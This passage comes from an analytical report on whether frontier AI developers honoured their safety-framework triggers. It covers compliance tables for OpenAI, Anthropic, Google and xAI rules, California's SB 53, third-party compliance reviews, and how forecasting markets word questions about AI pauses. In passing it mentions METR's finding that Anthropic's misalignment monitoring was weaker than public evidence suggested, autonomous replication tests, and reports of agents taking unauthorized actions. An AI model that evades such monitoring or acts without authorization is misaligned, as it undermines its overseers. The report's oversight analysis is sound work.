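| GPT-5.3-Codex: safeguards for internal use (same text) | Treated as met for hacking, argued away for lack of autonomy | Not taken | Yes, by a note on release day | None known | Not honoured (contested) |
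| Claude Opus 4: protection against misuse (Anthropic, version 2.1 or 2.2) | Not excluded | In place at release | No | Yes | Honoured in full (contested) |
| Claude Opus 4: protection against theft (probably version 2.1) | Not excluded | In place under the new text, unknown under the old | Yes, eight days before release | Some | Complied only with an amended rule (contested) |
| Claude Opus 4: define the next level first (Anthropic, 2023) | Met, on the 2023 wording | Threshold published, warning tests missing | Yes, 52 days before release | None known | Complied only with an amended rule |
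| Claude Opus 4.6: AI research threshold (version 2.2) | Judged not met, but not shown to be far off | Most safeguards already in place | No | Little | Honoured in part (contested) |
| Anthropic's general promise to pause (2023 to version 2.2) | No finding that it was met | None due | Withdrawn in February 2026 | None | Never tested (contested) |
| Anthropic's finding on AI research, November 2026 (version 3.4) | Met, on expected progress | Explanation due by mid-February 2027 | Narrowed in July | None yet | Cannot be determined |
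| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think: weapons (Google, before version 3.0) | Not excluded | Safety case and safeguards before release | No | Unknown | Honoured in full (contested) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro: hacking (Google, up to version 3.0) | Judged not met | More testing only | Reworded in September 2025 | Little | Never tested (contested) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon: assessment before release (version 3.1) | Unknown | No model card 13 days after release | No | Unknown | Cannot be determined |
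| Grok 4: limit on lying (xAI, August 2025) | Limit published after launch | None due | No earlier limit | None | Never tested |
| Grok 4.20: limit on lying (xAI, 2025) | Measured on a modified test | Unknown | The test changed | Unknown | Cannot be determined |
| Claude Mythos Preview restricted (Anthropic, version 3) | No rule on hacking | None due | No | Yes | Never tested |
| Anthropic's summer pause (version 3) | No binding rule | None due | No | Unknown | Never tested |
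| OpenAI's September pause (April 2025) | A safeguard failed | No pause named in the rule | No | Some | Never tested (contested) |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld (April 2025) | Probably Critical, never announced | Model withheld | No | Yes | Cannot be determined (contested) |

In all three entries marked "honoured in full", the developer complied by having safeguards in place when it released the model. No entry records a developer stopping all the development work that a threshold required it to stop. Eleven of the 19 entries are marked "never tested" or "cannot be determined", so a developer's overall record mostly reflects how rarely outsiders have been able to see its rules apply.

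### The contested entries

The Astra halt could receive any of four verdicts. If OpenAI had specified its standards for a Critical model by 7 August, it honoured the rule in full. If it had not, a strict judge could find that it did not honour the rule, because the halt let training continue. A cautious judge would withhold a verdict until OpenAI publishes the date on which it specified the standards. The best provisional verdict is that OpenAI honoured the rule in part, because it stopped its largest run and much other work but has had four months to publish a date that would clear it and has not done so.

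To release Astra, OpenAI had to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The framework lets OpenAI's leaders decide whether safeguards meet that standard, and they did so through the required procedure and published their reasons. A judge can therefore reach a verdict on whether OpenAI followed its rule, though the rule may be too weak. If the judge had to determine whether the safeguards were in fact sufficient, the verdict would have to stay open, because Apollo Research considered its own tests of the model's behaviour weak evidence.

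A judge who accepted OpenAI's reading would record "never tested" for GPT-5.3-Codex, because on that reading the duty applied only if the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody had demonstrated. A judge who saw the system card's note as a rule change might prefer "complied only with an amended rule", but that verdict requires a proper amendment, and OpenAI left the framework itself unchanged.

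The misuse entry for Claude Opus 4 is in doubt because the screening models at first covered only biological weapons. A strict judge would lower the entry to "in part", although Anthropic had other defences against the remaining weapons and its standard did not prescribe a particular tool for each. The entry on theft would rise to "honoured in full" if Anthropic showed that its controls in May 2025 met the older wording.

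Anthropic's finding on Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to judge. Anthropic had to show that the model was well short of the threshold for automated research, and it relied partly on a staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined Anthropic's later risk report on the same model. It cited METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys, and objected that the argument overlooked a large acceleration short of full automation. These objections support a verdict of "not honoured" on the finding alone, but the safeguards already running and the sabotage report raise the verdict to "in part".

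A promise to pause can be judged honoured or broken only if the company faced an occasion on which it had to choose whether to pause. Anthropic's promise was withdrawn without such a test, though some would call it broken. Williams and Freund were particularly concerned about its loss, although they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. Their prediction may be fair, but it doesn't establish that the promise was broken. The entry should always include the word "withdrawn", so that readers don't mistake the promise for a rule that stayed in place but was never triggered.

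Google's two contested entries depend on how far we trust its experts. For Deep Think's weapons risk, Google acted as if the model might have reached the critical level, so an error in its assessment would have mattered little for compliance. For hacking, it only added more testing and sped up work on safeguards, so if a Gemini model had in fact reached the critical level, the entry "never tested" would be wrong.

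OpenAI's September pause counts as voluntary because the framework does not require a pause when a safeguard fails. A judge could object that a duty to have working safeguards implies a duty to stop without them. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the release rule did specify a remedy. OpenAI withheld the model, as the rule would have required, but there is no record that it did so for that reason.

### What California makes developers publish

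SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main legal source of facts for these tests, though Claude Opus 4, Deep Think and Grok 4 were all released before then. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework, implement it and comply with it. The framework must cover thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal use, among other things.

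Before or when releasing a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. This summary helps in checking the condition and the safeguards at release. It helps little in checking pauses, because under the law a developer "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. For internal use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. Those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

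The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they are implementing or complying with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. OpenAI's account of its August restart is almost the only evidence that safeguards came first, so it helps that a knowing falsehood there could be illegal.

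Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the yearly revenue above which a company counts as a large developer. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that late amendments added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. An earlier draft required annual third-party audits of compliance from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law does not.

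Two less prominent provisions may matter more than the fines. Developers that redact a published document must describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could use the unredacted text to settle cases that outsiders cannot determine now. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, to the Attorney General or a federal authority.

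### Two frameworks at one company

The legal duty may not apply to the document that contains the trigger. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced its Frontier Governance Framework and described the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework identifies itself, not the Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI's framework under SB 53.

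The new framework describes its top tier of hacking ability in almost the same words as the Critical threshold. It also bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels, so the release rule for Astra had a legal counterpart by August. The halt rule had no counterpart beyond a sentence saying that OpenAI may approve a model for "continued development" when the risk is acceptable. The Attorney General could argue that this implies a bar when the risk is not acceptable, but that is a weak basis for a lawsuit.

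OpenAI could therefore have broken the halt rule without violating SB 53's duty to follow its own framework. A misleading public claim about the halt could still be illegal, because the ban on misstatements about managing catastrophic risk applies whichever document contains the rule.

Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that it contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Anyone judging whether a trigger was honoured now has to establish which promise is at issue before asking which version of it was in force.

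### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's model. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. That office could ask for the dates and records missing from several of these cases, but the act does not take effect until January 2027.

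Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a safety report on each covered model to the European Commission's AI Office, which gives the Office more access than the public has. OpenAI's framework, for example, commits the company to updating its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. OpenAI also assesses its framework at least once a year, and it must draw up and carry out a plan to correct any failure it finds to follow the framework.

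A duty to revisit the case for a model is directly relevant to whether safeguards last as long as they should. But OpenAI's public framework only summarises the one it keeps for the EU, so if the company concludes that it is in breach, outsiders may never find out.

### Third-party compliance reviews

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for filling these gaps. In a compliance review, an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own framework. Judging whether the framework is good enough is a separate task, called an adequacy review. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised compliance reviews, and Anthropic kept a yearly review of its main procedural commitments when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

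No existing type of firm is well suited to the work. The big accounting firms know how to review compliance but know little about frontier AI, while groups like METR and Apollo Research have the opposite strengths. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest pairing them. They sort the evidence a reviewer could use into four tiers, here applied to the Astra halt:

| Tier | Examples | What it could settle about Astra |
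|---|---|---|
| Structural | Board minutes, organisation charts | Who had authority to declare the halt over |
| Procedural | Internal reports, approval emails | When OpenAI adopted its requirements for a Critical model |
| Operational | Staff interviews, meetings | Whether teams understood what they had to stop |
| Technical | System logs, test results | Which training ran after 7 August |

The two facts that could change the Astra verdict are in the procedural and technical tiers. Under the least demanding version of the proposal, the reviewer sees only structural evidence and the company acknowledges only that a review took place. Such a review could easily have passed OpenAI without addressing the dispute.

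The simplest grading scale that Homewood and colleagues discuss is pass or fail, and another has three grades: compliant, partially compliant and noncompliant. Neither scale has a grade for a trigger that the company amended before its condition was met, or for one whose condition never occurred. A company that deleted its hardest rules could therefore score "compliant" on everything left. As an alternative, Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each commitment into specific controls that a reviewer can tick off, such as a named person responsible for keeping a safety case up to date. This would have made OpenAI's "halt further development" easier to assess, because the company would have had to list in advance what it would stop.

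Homewood and colleagues recommend a review every 12 months for regular use. They also describe reviews set off by an event, such as a model crossing an alert threshold, which would suit triggers better. A yearly review would have examined the Astra decisions months late. They warn that companies will resist reviews that could delay a release.

They also consider having the company delay certain actions until it complies in key areas, but the company could choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with, and so would again be judging its own compliance. Security is a more legitimate worry. They cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, and propose limiting what each reviewer can see and logging every file opened.

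Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification, because companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is strong where a rule depends on a judgement about risk, as OpenAI's release rule does, but much weaker for questions such as whether a training run stopped on a given day.

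### What METR could confirm

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside reviewer has been able to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July. The review, which METR called relatively lightweight, was based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was checking the review.

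Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

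That last finding is the most useful for judging compliance, because no reader of the public report could have reached it. But the reviewers had only Anthropic's description of the monitoring, so they could not confirm how well it worked. They also did not set out to check whether Anthropic had followed its policy. Their work was closer to an adequacy review, which a company can pass or fail whether or not it kept its own rules.

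Access has since improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk staff, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Anthropic can still redact non-public information. In its November assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, METR saw far more than the October reviewers had but could not publish most of its best evidence. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained unsure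 how to read it. Even when reviewers with inside access can establish what the company did, they may therefore be unable to tell whether a model met a threshold.

### What outsiders can check for themselves

| Test | What public documents can show | What needs inside access |
|---|---|---|
| Text in force | Dated frameworks and changelogs | The day the evidence arrived |
| Condition | The developer's finding, summaries of tests, some outside results | Full results, abandoned tests, the record of the decision |
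| Scope and timing | Whether customers can use the model | Which training and internal use continued |
| Duration | Release dates and announced restarts | Whether proof that the release condition held came before the restart |
| Change of rule | Both texts and the published reason | Whether the developer's controls met the old text |
| Extra cost | Delayed launches and restricted products | What the developer had planned to do anyway |

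Outsiders can run the test for rule changes almost entirely on their own if the old text is still available. SB 53 requires developers to publish a changed framework, but not to keep the previous version online. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on how the company's policy changed since the previous report, including the thresholds for automated research and for novel weapons. Other developers could easily include a similar section.

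Scope is the hardest test to apply from outside the company. When OpenAI issued its Astra warning, Li (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Work on New AI Model Over Cybersecurity Concerns* that the company was pausing some internal work, but nobody outside could tell how much. Withholding is much easier to check, because would-be customers can see whether they have access to the model. To verify a pause in training, outsiders have to rely on the developer's word, an employee who comes forward, or a reviewer who can read the logs.

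## Forecasting questions already asked about pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026, almost three years after forecasters began predicting whether AI companies would do so. Each forecasting question has written conditions for settling it, called resolution criteria, and a person or platform that applies them, called the resolver. Metaculus users submit probabilities and earn points for accuracy. Manifold users bet play money. Kalshi is a US exchange where a contract pays $1 if an event happens, so a price of 10 cents implies a chance of roughly 10%.

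### Three questions on Metaculus

*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) opened on Metaculus on 30 September 2023, eleven days after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. Fifty-two forecasters predicted whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause any of their models before 2025 "because they detect dangerous capabilities". The question resolved No for all three companies on 13 January 2025.

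This wording comes close to a trigger because it ties the pause to something the company found in its model. But the resolver has to know both what a company did and why. Outsiders could not have told whether a company had quietly stopped a training run for a month. That could easily happen, since Anthropic disclosed its summer 2026 pause only after it ended. The No resolution therefore means that no such pause became known.

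The second question, Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), avoids this problem by requiring an announcement. It opened on 1 March 2024 and closed on 1 January 2026. According to a copy of the question on Manifold, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, at least one of the three companies had to announce that it was "pausing all training runs above a certain size, citing safety reasons". A pause of any length counted.

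The Metaculus forecast fell from 5% with 82 participants to 2.5% with 85, and had reached 0.1% by the last months before the deadline. Manifold's users at one point put the chance at 12%. No announcement of this kind is known from before 2026, so the question should have resolved No. Forlini described the August 2026 pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety.

The weak point is "a certain size", because the criteria don't specify who chooses the size or when. If a company stops only its largest run, a resolver could pick a size just below that run and correctly find that every run above it has stopped, so pausing one run would be enough. If the company has to name the size itself, almost no real pause would count, because OpenAI and Anthropic have described their pauses by model, type of training or level of security.

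The third is a conditional pair, meaning two forecasts of the same event, one assuming that a condition is met and the other assuming that it is not. In Metaculus' *LLM training paused for dangerous capability?*, the condition was that a large language model would pass a test of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) before 2025. ARA is a model's ability to obtain money and computing power, copy itself and cope with obstacles without human help. The 28 forecasters gave a 3% chance of a pause if a model passed and 1% if none did.

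No model passed, so Metaculus resolved the second forecast as No and annulled the first, meaning that nobody was scored on it. The annulled forecast was the one that could have shown whether a developer would stop after finding a dangerous ability. The results showed only that no developer stopped without such a finding. Any question about a trigger could be annulled for the same reason while the trigger's condition is rarely met.

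The 3% still shows that these forecasters thought a pause in training very unlikely, even if a model could spread by itself. They may have expected developers to ignore the danger, to respond with safeguards, or to have no rule that covered it.

### Kalshi's contract on any pause

Kalshi's contract is the broadest of these questions. It has been open since 19 December 2024 and covers xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind until 1 January 2027. The payout criterion in Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, the contract's full terms, has three parts:

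- One of the companies must have "paused development or training on any model".
- This includes a pause on "all models above a certain parameter count or with some other constraint". (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model.)
- A pause on "any other AI research, for safety reasons" also counts.

The criterion sets no minimum length and does not require the pause to cover the company's best models. Read literally, it would be met if one of the four companies stopped a small experiment for an afternoon because a researcher was worried about it.

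ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) recorded a price of 10% for the Kalshi contract on 3 June 2026. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*, a page on another site that offered the contract, showed 13%. In January a Kalshi user called quinz had complained that the question was "so weird", because companies routinely pause development and delay models over safety concerns. Given the low prices, traders evidently did not expect Kalshi to count those routine pauses and delays. Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, which preserves quinz's comment, describes the contract as in effect a bet on whether the New York Times will publish a certain type of article.

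The market's rules are also inconsistent about sources. The full terms list the four companies and the New York Times, while the shorter rules that traders saw on the market page list only the New York Times. A pause that a company announces on its own website would satisfy the full terms, but a trader relying on the shorter rules could reasonably wait for the newspaper to confirm it.

Kalshi also bars the companies' employees, and anyone else with important non-public information, from trading. The rule is fair to other traders, but it prevents the people who know whether a training run has stopped from legally influencing the price.

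### How the Kalshi contract should have settled

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The contract should then have expired early and paid out as Yes under its terms, because OpenAI is one of the named sources, reinforcement learning is training, and a partial pause is enough.

Someone who had bet on No could have raised three objections:

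- The market page named only the New York Times, and even the full terms join the companies' releases and the newspaper's reporting with "and", which might mean that both are needed.
- OpenAI was tightening the security of its training systems, which is arguably different from safety.
- OpenAI paused only part of its work.

The first objection is the most serious because a trader could have relied on the shorter rules in good faith, but the list in the full terms reads more naturally as a set of places to look than as a double requirement. The second objection is weak because, according to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in had underscored the urgency of bringing "safety and security up to model capabilities", and presented the pause as a way of pacing development. The third fails because the criterion covers training on "any model".

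It is unconfirmed whether Kalshi paid out after the announcement and whether any trader disputed the result. The terms let Kalshi start a review of the outcome "at its sole discretion" and decide the payouts itself if the sources do not settle the matter.

By the autumn, traders elsewhere thought a pause much more likely. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported the odds on 10 October from Polymarket, another prediction market. The article treated this as a 40% chance that Anthropic would halt all training, with effects on chip makers and power suppliers. But "pauses AI training" could also mean stopping a few runs, as in Anthropic's summer pause, which would hardly affect chip makers. Investors who read only the headline could not tell which event traders were betting on.

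### A Manifold market that may leave out OpenAI

Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* covers announcements before 2027. The company must cite safety as its primary reason and take a concrete step, such as halting the training of specific models, delaying a product or cutting its research budget. The resolver can rely on company announcements, securities filings, or statements by company leaders in major news outlets. The price was 25%, but trading volume was only about 120 units of play money, so the price is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

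These criteria are clearer than Kalshi's in some ways. They specify the acceptable evidence, give examples of what counts, and exclude statements about "prioritizing safety" that don't lead to a pause. They also count delayed releases, which Kalshi's payout criterion does not mention.

The market could exclude both companies that paused, because it defines a major company as one with a market capitalisation above $100 billion or yearly revenue above $50 billion. Market capitalisation is the total value of a company's listed shares. OpenAI's shares were not listed when it paused in August, and Anthropic's were not listed that summer either. Their pauses therefore count only if their revenue was high enough or the resolver accepts valuations set by private investors.

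Under the market's notes, complying with regulation does not count as a safety-motivated pause. This sensibly excludes a company that stops only because a regulator orders it to. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer that stopped because its framework required it would also be complying with the law. A strict resolver might then refuse to count the pause because the developer's commitment was legally binding.

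The Manifold market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* uses a narrower definition of "pause". One of its options is a capabilities pause of at least a month, which the creator defines as an agreement between frontier companies not to advance capabilities. The creator specifies that a month without new models is not enough. The definition requires an agreement between companies, so a pause by a single company would not count, however long or complete.

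### A threshold crossed by a company and not by a model

FutureSearch's *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination* covers a trigger's condition, not the developer's response to it. The forecasting service gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would make such a determination before 21 May 2027. It published this forecast after Anthropic disclosed on 10 November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research.

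FutureSearch concluded that the disclosure does not resolve the question, although the threshold is one of those the question lists and the title alone would suggest a Yes. The criteria require a formal public statement that "a model crosses" the threshold, or the activation of equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic made its finding about the company as a whole without naming a model.

That is the right reading, because detailed criteria normally override a title. But FutureSearch observes that Anthropic increasingly assesses automated research for the company as a whole, so Anthropic may never make a statement about one model. It could pass the threshold by a wide margin and still not meet this part of the criteria.

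FutureSearch therefore relies mainly on the second route, the activation of safeguards. Anthropic's roadmap sets target dates of 1 January 2027 for comprehensive monitoring of AI development and 15 January for a framework on the pace of that development. The next Risk Report is due around February. FutureSearch thinks the report will probably record safeguards that qualify, but warns that Anthropic might describe them as policy updates or progress towards a goal without announcing that it had activated them.

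The 78% is therefore largely a forecast of how Anthropic will describe its work. Much of the work its policy ties to this threshold had begun before the finding, so a resolver would have to decide when a continuing project counts as an activated safeguard. Two forecasters could agree about everything Anthropic will do by May and still give very different probabilities.

### The same events under each wording

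The table below applies the questions' wordings to events from 2026, ignoring the deadlines. The Manifold column counts each company as large enough, the conditional pair's column leaves out the condition, and the FutureSearch column extends the question about Anthropic to OpenAI.

Dario Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic would delay pretraining of its next model from November to at least January, according to Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* (2026), a digest of press coverage. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period before certain uses of new frontier models.

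| Event in 2026 | Model paused for dangerous capabilities (Metaculus, 2023) | All runs above a size paused (Metaculus, 2024) | Training paused for dangerous capability (Metaculus pair) | Any training, development or research paused (Kalshi) | Pause or limit by a major company (Manifold) | Model over next threshold, or safeguards activated (FutureSearch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex released, February | No | No | No | No | No | Arguable |
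| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, April | Arguable | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's partial pause and finding on Astra, August to September | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause of some training, summer | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's pause after a network gap, September | No | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | Arguable | No | No | Arguable | Yes | No |
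| Anthropic's finding on AI research, November | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run delayed, November | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | No |

Anthropic's summer pause is the clearest case of an event that gives opposite answers to two forecasting questions. The company stopped some training of unreleased models over safety concerns, which is enough for a Yes on Kalshi's question. It did not announce that it would stop all training runs above a given size, so the answer to the 2024 Metaculus question is No.

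The tense of an announcement can affect how a question resolves. International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (1 September 2026) describes Anthropic in its headline as "pausing" some training and evaluations, although the training pause had already ended. The Metaculus question requires a company to announce that it *is* pausing, so a strict resolver could reject a pause announced after it had ended. Kalshi's wording, "have paused", covers that case.

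OpenAI's August pause is harder to classify. OpenAI held back its largest run while smaller ones continued, which resembles a limit by size, but it named no size and described a hold only on reinforcement learning. The better answer to the 2024 question is No, though a resolver who could choose the size afterwards could defend Yes. In September, OpenAI stopped work on its "most capable models", which may not be the ones with the largest training runs.

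The case for answering Yes for August is clearer on the 2023 Metaculus question. OpenAI paused some work on Astra because of what the model could do in hacking tests. The question does not require the capability to reach a formal threshold, so it does not matter that OpenAI had then only failed to rule out the Critical level. The answer is less certain for training alone, because OpenAI announced its pause on reinforcement learning mainly as a step to improve security and has not said how much of the paused Astra work was training.

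The questions also differ on whether withholding a model from release is enough to count. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public but did not say it had stopped developing it, so this counts as Yes under Manifold's market and No under Kalshi's contract. GPT-6.1 Astra is arguable under Kalshi's contract because OpenAI abandoned that version but kept using its base model. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's delayed training run counts as a pause, because the training had not started and safety may not have been the reason for the delay.

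### Why none of them settles whether a trigger was honoured

None of the questions about pauses mentions a developer's own rules. FutureSearch's question includes Anthropic's threshold, but not whether Anthropic then follows its policy. The conditional pair has the most suitable structure, a condition followed by a response. But its condition was a general test of ability, whether or not any developer had adopted it, and only a pause counted as a response.

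This makes a No very hard to interpret. On the public evidence, Anthropic honoured its release rule on misuse for Claude Opus 4, and Google did the same for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Neither had to pause, so the questions about pauses would resolve No. They would also resolve No for GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI probably failed to take a step its framework required. Under FutureSearch's wording, that case might resolve Yes, because OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and added safeguards against misuse.

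A Yes is no easier to interpret, because Kalshi's contract resolves Yes for both OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's summer pause. OpenAI's pause was subject to a written halt rule and may not have fully met it, while no binding rule required Anthropic's.

How much forecasters trust developers to keep their rules also cannot be inferred from the prices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 5% chance that a model will meet a trigger's condition this year and a 90% chance that the developer will then pause. That forecaster puts the chance of a pause under that trigger at 4.5%. A second forecaster, who sees a 45% chance that the condition will be met and a 10% chance that the developer will then pause, also arrives at 4.5%, so both would make the same bet even though only the first trusts the developer.

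## How to write a question that resolves without dispute

A forecast about a trigger is of little use unless forecasters and readers have the same event in mind. Forecasters check this with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every future fact could settle it without using judgement or asking what a word means.

### The clairvoyance test

The test comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978) set it out in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, for analysts who interview experts and turn their opinions into probabilities. They explained that a clairvoyant could not give "the price of wheat in 1980" without knowing the quantity, the kind of wheat, the date, the exchange, and whether to quote the buying or the selling price. They proposed the closing price of 10,000 bushels on 30 June 1980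 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange, which still leaves out the kind of wheat.

Ronald Howard called the same idea the clarity test in *Decision Analysis* (1988). Forecasters now often credit it to the political scientist Philip Tetlock, as Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* do.

Many capability thresholds fail the clairvoyant test. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement is a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, sustained for "several months". A clairvoyant who knew the release date and scores of every future model would still need definitions of "generational" and "several months" to judge whether the threshold had been reached.

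A question must pass the clairvoyance test, but the resolver must also be able to find the answer. "Did OpenAI change Astra's weights on 10 August?" is clear, but outsiders can't answer it. Metaculus annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question is not, and resolves it as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts. Forecasters get no score in either case.

### How settlements go wrong

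Lehner, Michelson and colleagues pointed out in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012) that forecasting research is effectively limited to forecasts that give numerical probabilities for clearly defined events, so much less is known about how well people forecast vaguely defined events.

Polymarket settles its markets through a system called UMA, in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody challenges it. If somebody does, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit money. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. That average is a poor guide to questions about whether a company kept its word, because it includes many bets with obvious answers, such as sports results. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized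 Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) identifies ambiguity in ordinary language as one of the system's risks.

The best-known dispute was over whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, had worn a suit. He had vowed not to wear one until the war ended, and Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether he would. According to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he wore a jacket to the Pope's funeral that might have counted. Most news organisations did not call it a suit, so the voters settled on No. Over the next few months he wore similar outfits, and the press began to call them suits. The voters were supposed to follow both their own precedent and the media consensus, which now conflicted. They switched sides several times before settling on No again. A menswear commentator told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people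 would not think of it as one.

A question about a pause could easily end in the same kind of dispute. News outlets used different verbs for OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, so a resolver relying on their wording could have defended more than one answer.

Some disputes arise because a question's wording turns out to be unclear years later. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell meat grown from cultured cells for under $100. Near the end of 2021, nobody was sure what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, and the two sides needed an arbiter. Other disputes arise because the headline and the criteria don't match. A reply to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a LessWrong post, describes a Kalshi market about debt in which traders lost a lot of money for this reason. Metaculus' *Question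 Approval Checklist* has moderators check that the headline covers neither more nor less than the criteria.

### What vagueness does to a forecast

Suppose a question asks whether a developer will "pause" after its next dangerous finding. On a strict reading, where all training of the model must stop, a forecaster sees a 10% chance. On a loose reading, where stopping one run is enough, the chance is 70%. If the resolver is equally likely to apply either reading, the honest forecast is:

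0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 70% = 40%

Neither event has a 40% chance of happening, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot work out the other two. The forecast also depends more on how the resolver reads the question than on what the developer does. It would move by 30 percentage points if the forecaster learned which reading would apply, but would rise by only 5 if the chance that the developer stops all training (the strict reading) doubled from 10% to 20%.

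Two people who agree completely about the developer can seem to disagree because they expect the resolver to read the question differently. Suppose both see a 70% chance that the question resolves "yes" under a loose reading and a 10% chance under a strict one. If one thinks there is a 20% chance that the resolver will read it loosely, and the other thinks 80%, their forecasts are 22% and 58%.

Vagueness also makes forecasters' scores worse. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the result, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0, so lower is better. A forecaster who knew in advance how the question would be read would expect an average score of 0.15 here, while one who didn't know and had to forecast 40% would expect 0.24. That difference of 0.09 is nearly as large as the average score of 0.108 that Metaculus reports for its community's forecasts on questions that resolved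 in 2021.

### Conditional questions

A forecast that a developer will honour a trigger combines the chance that a model will meet the condition with the chance that the developer will then do what the rule requires. Stael von Holstein and Matheson advised splitting such quantities. In their example, someone forecasting sales of a new product makes one estimate assuming a competitor launches a similar product and another assuming it does not.

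In a conditional pair, Metaculus annuls whichever forecast assumed the outcome that did not occur, as it did with its pair on dangerous capabilities and pauses in training.

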